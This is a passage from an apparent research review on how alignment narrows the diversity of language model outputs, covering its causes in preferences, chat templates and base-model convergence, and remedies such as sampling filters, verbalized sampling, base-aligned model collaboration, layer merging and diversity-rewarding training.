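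Collecting more comparisons would not solve this problem. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, a reward model that perfectly predicts the annotators' choices also reproduces their preference for conventional responses.

A small poetry contest run by West and Potts gives indirect support for the idea that people prefer familiar text. For each of four topics, people compared four-line poems from three 70-billion-parameter models: the base model, Meta Instruct and the full Tulu version. Each model contributed five poems per topic. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant, and people preferred its poem overall on only one topic. Preference rose with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and was almost unrelated to originality (−0.08). However, four topics is a small sample, and a pleasant poem isn't necessarily one to which a base model assigns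 high probability.

The formula also doesn't explain why aligned models usually write longer answers. A response's probability shrinks with length, so rewarding probability alone would favour very short ones. The formula makes more sense as a description of how people choose between responses of similar length.

Annotators' choices also can't directly explain narrowing during SFT, which uses no comparisons. In the hide-and-seek results for the 70-billion-parameter models, about half of the fall from the base model to the full Tulu recipe had happened by the end of SFT. Raters could still have had an indirect effect if models trained on their preferences wrote the SFT examples. The evidence makes a preference for familiar text a plausible cause of later narrowing but doesn't show how much that preference contributes.

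### What the chat format does

The text around a request could also narrow the range of responses. Aligned models normally receive requests inside a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's message and the start of the assistant's reply. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) cites *The Price of Format* (Yun and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that structured templates make output less diverse. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning examples all use the same layout, so the layout becomes a strong cue for a typical assistant's answer.

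Fortier and colleagues tested a similar cue on three base models from the Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, each with about seven or eight billion parameters. The plain prompt introduced a metaphor about a topic, such as time, and left the model to finish the sentence "time is". A second prompt put three well-known metaphors before the plain prompt, and a third put "Sure! Happy to help." before it. In all three models, the third prompt produced metaphors that were, on average, more alike than those from the other two prompts, even though none of the models had been trained as an assistant.

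Chat markers are not necessary for this effect, since the three well-known metaphors also narrowed the output. The amount of narrowing depended heavily on the examples. With another set of common metaphors in the prompt, Llama's base model compared time to a river in 82% of its answers and to a thief in 17%. With less conventional metaphors, those two images made up only 29% of the answers, and the rest used 26 different images. The example metaphors contained neither a river nor a thief, so the model was apparently following their conventional style rather than copying them.

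West and Potts gave the aligned models their usual chat templates and the base models plain text, so the gaps they measured between the two combine the effects of training and format. The differences between the Tulu versions are easier to interpret because those versions share a template. Running the aligned models without the template, and the base models with an assistant-style opening, would help separate the two effects. There is good evidence that surrounding text can narrow a model's output, but how much of the gap comes from chat templates is still unknown.

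### Convergence that starts in the base model

Fortier and colleagues make a broader claim: base models already have strong preferences for particular answers, and alignment reveals and amplifies them. They began by comparing the training stages of four models on 100 open-ended requests, with 50 responses per request. The table gives the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the responses, where a higher figure means less diversity:

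| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |

Responses were already very similar after SFT, and reinforcement learning changed little. Fortier and colleagues describe the effect of DPO as modest, but this understates its effect on Tulu, where it removed about a third of the embedding distance that remained after SFT, compared with about 14% for Olmo. The table doesn't show how much similarity SFT added, because Fortier and colleagues did not run the base models on these requests.

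They then fine-tuned the small Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that taught it the sentence pattern. None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that the model later produced most often. Even so, the model compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map more often than to anything else. On average, the most common image for each of the five topics made up 39% of the metaphors.

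The effect of adding a single metaphor per topic to the training set depended heavily on the image. When the metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image appeared in 48–92% of later metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12%. Food images, such as time as a sandwich, did not carry over to later metaphors at all, even though the test prompt was identical to the training prompt.

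From this, Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it, though their own results don't support the claim that it can't introduce it. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training set, and developers' SFT collections can contain millions of examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) also cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Thousands of similar examples can evidently create a stock answer, even if a single odd one may have little effect.

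The base models provide the most direct evidence for existing preferences. The table shows each model's favourite image under the assistant-style prompt, with its share of the metaphors:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 base | Olmo 3 base | Qwen3 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
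| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

Llama's most common image for each topic accounts for an average of 44% of its metaphors, slightly more than after the small SFT run. A prompt can therefore concentrate a base model's metaphors about as much as light fine-tuning does. The result is strongest for time. For nostalgia, at least two-thirds of each model's metaphors used an image other than the most common one.

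This is compatible with the finding that base models are more varied. With a plain prompt, a base model can continue many kinds of document, and its metaphors for nostalgia included "a form of schizophrenia" and the smell of vanilla in a grandmother's kitchen. An assistant-style prompt mostly limits it to one kind of document and the conventional answers that come with it. Alignment may have the same effect whenever someone asks a question.

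Selection probably explains only part of the loss. Under the assistant-style prompt, the Olmo 3 base model overwhelmingly called time a thief, but the printed responses from its three fine-tuned versions all compare time to a river. There is only one such response per version and the prompt is slightly different, but this agreement would be unlikely if fine-tuning had not changed the base model's preference. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that favourites can change during alignment, and suggest that base models contain several conventional answers and training determines which one dominates. If so, examples from only a few teacher models could easily change the dominant answer.

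A good test of this account would be to repeat the random-number task after giving the base models an opening like "Sure! Happy to help," which West and Potts did not do. If a base model then answered 7 most of the time, alignment would mainly have selected a pattern the model already had. If its answers stayed fairly evenly distributed, alignment must have created most of the concentration.

It is also unclear where the base models' own favourites come from. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that models favour 42 because it is common in training data. But Fortier and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that an image's frequency in the pretraining data alone does not predict which images models converge on. They didn't analyse the data in detail, and their experiments cover only five topics. There is good evidence that some convergence begins before alignment,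 but this does not mean that pretraining explains most of it.

### Which requests get stock answers

Matthews and Hamilton (2026) examined which kinds of request lead to repetitive output in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics, had 19 aligned models write prompts for each combination, and gave the prompts to 16 of those models, which wrote more than 1.1 million poems. Because each combination had many differently worded prompts, repetition couldn't come from the wording of one prompt.

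Matthews and Hamilton measured the overlap in content words between poems that the same model wrote in the same form and on the same topic. The overlap depended heavily on the form. Haiku had the highest average overlap (0.159), even though longer texts usually share more words, and couplets had the lowest (0.082). Two different models also began their haiku about imprisonment with nearly the same line, "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine".

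Some words and phrases were common in all the models' poems, while others were common in only one model family's. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26–53% of theirs, but no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". This pattern is consistent with influence from both shared text and each developer's own data or training, but the study can't separate the two because it included no base models.

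The models could also use many more words than they regularly did. Even the least varied model rhymed 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31–50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because each model wrote tens of thousands of poems, and a larger collection contains more distinct pairs, so its top 1% includes more of them.

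Matthews and Hamilton suggest that unusual requests bring out variety close to that of human poets, and they advise users to make their requests specific. This seems reasonable, but their clearest evidence is about form, and they give no breakdown by topic. Fortier and colleagues compared training stages and found that the type of request also has a lasting effect. The requests with the most similar responses after SFT were nearly the same ones after DPO and reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

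### Variation worth keeping

The kind of variety worth keeping also differs between tasks. Someone sampling random numbers needs the right frequencies. A poet looking for ideas needs different images, while a student who asks for several solutions to a math problem needs different methods that reach the same answer. For a question with one correct short answer, different wordings may have no value.

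The number of outputs that people will compare matters too. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected stories from 20 models and found that, without any countermeasures, two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average. A model would repeat names about as often if it chose evenly from only 14 of them. This repetition is a problem for a publisher with a thousand stories, though not for someone who reads only one.

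A general diversity score can miss the variety that a task requires. Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors for time, which would not help a writer who wanted a new image. Yet the embeddings of its metaphors had an average similarity of 0.69, lower than the average for any model in the stage comparison, so by that measure they look fairly varied.

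## Whether suppressed responses can be recovered

Developers and users can make an aligned model's output more varied in several ways. Any of them could bring back good answers that alignment made rare, but also the stray code and nonsense that developers wanted to remove.

### Temperature and token filters

The simplest remedy is a higher temperature, which flattens the next-token distribution. It does little for an aligned model, whose branching factor can be as low as 1.2, because most of the tokens that gain probability make no sense.

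Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 98%, ten other good tokens have 0.1% each, and 100,000 useless tokens share the last 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the most likely token falls to 30% and the ten other good tokens rise to 3% in total, but the useless tokens rise to 66%. Each useless token is still much less likely than any good one, but there are far more of them.

Filters are meant to cut off this tail. Besides top-p, common ones are top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens, and min-p, which keeps tokens with at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. In the example, keeping the top 11 tokens and raising the temperature would make all the good tokens almost equally likely. This works only because the good tokens rank above all the useless ones and we know how many good tokens there are.

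Banayeeanzade and colleagues (May 2026) attribute the failure of sampling rules to two kinds of miscalibration. A model has order calibration if it ranks every valid token above every invalid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid responses that begin with it. For example, a model with shape calibration that is asked for a random digit gives each digit a probability of 10%.

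To test the model's ranking of possible next tokens, researchers forced it to use a particular token, let it finish the text and had a judge model score the result. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B continued a short story that began with "In". The token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story", but the token ranked 35,007th led to a story about Darth Vader's castle that got full marks. A cut-off loose enough to include that token would also include many bad ones. The judge agreed with people on about 81% of 100 texts. The scoring was strict, since a text apparently needed at least 9 out of 10 to count as valid, and a story that began "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" got 8.

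These losses compound over a response. If a filter discards 10% of the valid continuations at each of 50 steps, only about 0.5% of the valid responses remain reachable.

Temperature has a similar problem even when the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one. Suppose two tokens are valid at each step, and each token in the ranking is a tenth as likely as the one above it. The valid tokens get 90% and 9%, so 99% of samples are valid at each step, but the effective number of valid tokens is only 1.36. After ten steps, about 90% of responses are valid, but their effective number is about 21 out of 1,024. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which diversity shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that offer a real choice.

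They also compared the filters at similar quality, using each filter's most diverse setting that kept validity at 80% or more. Mean embedding distance was 0.25 with temperature alone, 0.25 with top-p, 0.29 with min-p and 0.33 with top-k. An "oracle" that sampled only from tokens judged valid, and only for the first two steps, reached 0.40. The reported spreads of 0.11 to 0.15 are as large as most of these differences, so the ranking is uncertain. The result still suggests that the models can produce good alternatives that ordinary filters miss. Larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better, and the study did not determine which stage of training causes the miscalibration.

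### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the prompt rather than the sampling settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this example prompt: "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The model writes a list, perhaps giving one joke a probability of 0.35 and another 0.25. A program then picks a joke at random in proportion to those numbers, so the model doesn't have to make the random choice itself. The model also writes each joke with the earlier ones in its context, which discourages repeats.

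An independent test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) suggests that the list matters more than the probabilities. The table shows the percentage of possible answers to simple questions that each prompt produced when the model could list up to 20 or 100 answers:

| Prompt | Llama 8B, 20 answers | Llama 8B, 100 answers | GPT-4o, 20 answers | GPT-4o, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a list | 66.7 | 92.4 | 67.2 | 92.8 |
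| Same request, with probabilities | 66.7 | 93.8 | 62.3 | 87.2 |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 60.3 | 89.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |

Asking for probabilities made almost no difference for Llama and lowered GPT-4o's coverage. When the instructions were in the system prompt, as in the original method, it raised coverage at 100 answers from 83.0% to 89.3% for Llama and from 76.3% to 77.6% for GPT-4o, but the plain request still did better. These figures compare different ways of asking for a list, so they don't show how much asking for a list improves coverage over repeated single requests. They also don't count the wrong answers in each list.

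Another prompt, String Seed of Thought, has the model write a random string and use it as a source of randomness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports that it raised the average embedding distance of Qwen3-8B's responses on four open-ended tasks from 0.174 to 0.230. But on NoveltyBench, one of the four tasks, the quality score fell from 4.90 to 0.46, so much of the added variety there was probably useless.

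### Switching between the base and aligned models

If the base model gives more varied responses and the aligned model gives better ones, a program could use both models. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took open-ended requests from real conversations, sampled ten responses to each, and grouped the responses by meaning. The base version of Llama-3-8B produced 8.13 groups on average, and the aligned version produced 2.58. A reward model gave the base version an average score of 1.28 and the aligned version 7.62.

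Neither ratio should be taken too literally. Off-topic responses probably form their own groups, which inflates the base model's count, and the zero point of a reward score is often arbitrary.

Their method, BACo, writes one response with both models. The best-performing version works as follows:

1. The aligned model writes the first token.
2. At the end of each word, the program checks the aligned model's most probable next token. If it is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it.
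3. Otherwise, the program checks the base model's most probable next token. If its probability is below a threshold, the base model writes the next word. If not, the aligned model does.
4. The response ends only when an end marker is the aligned model's first choice.

With a higher threshold, the base model generates more of the text. The rule is almost the reverse of nudging, which uses an aligned model where the base model is uncertain. BACo uses the base model at those points to add variety.

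Wang and colleagues varied each method's settings, plotted diversity against quality, and measured the area under the curve. Averaged over three tasks and many pairs of measures, the area was 0.403 for BACo, 0.261 for nudging, 0.186 for the aligned model at different temperatures, and 0.098 for the base model. A method can score higher by having a wider range of settings as well as by getting better results at any one of them.

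With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 15% of BACo's response pairs had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p sampling at the same average reward. BACo therefore recovered some variety without a measured loss of quality, although most pairs were still similar.

On NoveltyBench, switching between the models at random did nearly as well as the best rule, with an area of 0.451 compared with 0.474. But the gains from random switching were mostly in wording, and it did much worse on measures of meaning. Using two aligned models instead of one base and one aligned model gave an area of only 0.014, so most of the useful variety seems to come from the base model.

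Four expert annotators also preferred BACo. On NoveltyBench, they rated its quality at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the aligned model, and judged its responses more diverse for 79% of requests. On the real conversations, they rated BACo's quality at 3.83 and the aligned model's at 3.44. These gaps are surprising because the reward model scored the two almost equally (5.85 for BACo and 5.93 for the aligned model). The aligned model had scored 7.62 in the first experiment, so Wang and colleagues may have run it at a higher temperature here, which would make it a weaker baseline than the model people normally use.

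BACo needs both models in memory and took 22.9 seconds per response in a test where the aligned model alone took 9.8. At high thresholds, it also tends to end responses too early.

### Joining layers from both models

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. In October 2026, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, built single models from the layers of a base model and its aligned version:

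1. Choose a split point i in a stack of L layers.
2. Copy the input stage and layers 1 to i from the aligned model.
3. Copy layers i + 1 to L and the output stage from the base model.
4. Run the result as an ordinary model, with no averaging of weights and no further training.

The design is based on the hypothesis that lower layers have more influence on variety in wording and upper layers on variety in meaning. The tests used versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about seven billion parameters, with ten outputs for each of 500 inputs per task. As the split point moved up, variety in meaning generally shifted from the base model's level towards the aligned model's. Reversing the order of the models lowered variety in wording at most split points, which fits the hypothesis.

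For translation and summarisation, Sumita and colleagues also measured quality. The table compares merging with changing the temperature. Each figure is the area covered by a method's points on a plot of variety in meaning against quality, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model and task | Merged models | Base model, varied temperature | Aligned model, varied temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, translation | 17.6 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
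| Llama 2, summarisation | 10.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation | 11.5 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5, summarisation | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0 |

Merging worked clearly better than changing the temperature for Llama 2, but for Qwen it was no better than changing the base model's temperature. The aligned Qwen model did badly partly because every model got plain prompts without the chat template. Its quality was below the base model's, so it was not a fair example of an aligned model.

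Sumita and colleagues measured diversity but not quality for stories and dialogue, where variety would be most useful. Some merged Qwen models wrote stories that varied more in meaning than the base model's, which could mean new ideas or broken text. For translations and summaries, they point out that differences in meaning can be errors, because the output should stay faithful to its source. Merged models may also lose some of the aligned model's safety training.

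### Rewarding variety and quality together

Further training can reward a model for good responses that differ from each other. *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) does this with a mode-conditioned reinforcement learning method called MoDA. Its main experiments start from Qwen3-8B, which is already aligned.

Before training, this model writes five responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The scores set a minimum quality for that prompt:

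threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. A response can therefore pass even if it scores below the starting model's average of 5.

Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt six times, each time with a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6".
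2. The reward model scores each response, and responses with higher scores get a larger quality reward, up to a limit.
3. A response that meets the threshold also gets a diversity reward, equal to its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five.
4. The program subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and formatting faults.
5. GRPO makes responses with above-average rewards more probable for their role.

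Limiting the quality reward gives very good responses almost the same score, which weakens one cause of narrowing among acceptable answers. Comparing each response with the one most similar to it prevents one outlier from earning a diversity reward for the whole group. If five responses are identical and one is different, only the different one gets that reward.

After training, a user can include the role instructions to get a varied set of answers, or leave them out to get an ordinary answer. The table shows results for three tasks with the role instructions included. In HypoBench, the model proposes hypotheses that explain data, and in PreScience, it proposes ideas for new research papers. "Reasoning" indicates whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

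| Task | Reasoning | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | No | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench | No | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| PreScience | No | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
| NoveltyBench | Yes | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| HypoBench | Yes | 0.164 | 0.875 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| PreScience | Yes | 0.136 | 0.194 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

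Distance rose in all six comparisons, but quality fell in five. The loss of quality was small compared with the gain in variety on HypoBench, but was about 30% on NoveltyBench with reasoning.

The main result, a 265% increase in distance on a set of open-ended chat requests, comes without a quality score for the varied responses. The quality figure reported with it is average accuracy on seven general tests, which rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The model was tested without the role instructions, so this figure shows that training did not damage its ordinary answers, but it doesn't measure the quality of the varied ones.

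For example, when asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six printed samples. MoDA's six roles gave six different books, including *The Great Gatsby*, but four of the titles contained the word "night". One of these was *The Night Fire*, a crime novel that seems an odd answer to the question.

MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher than the starting model's when both had the same role instructions, so prompting alone doesn't explain the gain. When training rewarded only diversity, accuracy with the role instructions collapsed. One version of DARLING, an earlier method that multiplies quality by diversity, raised distance on PreScience from 0.155 to 0.541, but quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33.

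Variety can also help during training, because reinforcement learning can reward only the solutions a model tries. *PRISM* (October 2026, unrelated to the conversation dataset of that name) reports that a model with adjustable diversity kept its attempts at mathematics and code problems more varied during reinforcement learning.

### Erased or only improbable

Alignment with a KL penalty leaves every response possible in theory, so the practical question is whether a method can make good responses common again without also making bad ones common.

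Results from BACo and layer merging are not evidence that suppressed responses can be recovered from the aligned model alone, because both methods take words or layers from the base model. The combined system can produce varied and fairly good text, but the aligned model might not be able to do so by itself.

The forced-token test is more direct. After the program inserted an unlikely word, Qwen3.5-35B wrote a good story around it, so the ability to continue from that word had survived training, even though the model would almost never have chosen the word itself. MoDA also started from an aligned model and used no example responses. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the MoDA-trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the starting model. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that the starting model's capacity limits the variety this training can produce.

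Scaling some of an aligned model's weights can also make its answers more original. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, ran six aligned models on contrasting prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They identified weights that were important for the first kind of prompt but not the second and multiplied them by a constant, with no further training. In a study with 720 people, the changed models' ideas for unusual uses of everyday objects scored higher for originality (d = 0.36) and surprise (d = 0.43), but lower for usefulness.

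These results make it likely that aligned models can still produce many good responses, and that alignment mainly makes those responses improbable. They don't show that the recovered responses are the ones alignment suppressed, since a model with new roles or altered weights may produce answers that its base version rarely gave. To test this directly, researchers could collect good, unusual responses from a base model, measure their probability under the aligned version, and check which ones become common again under each remedy.
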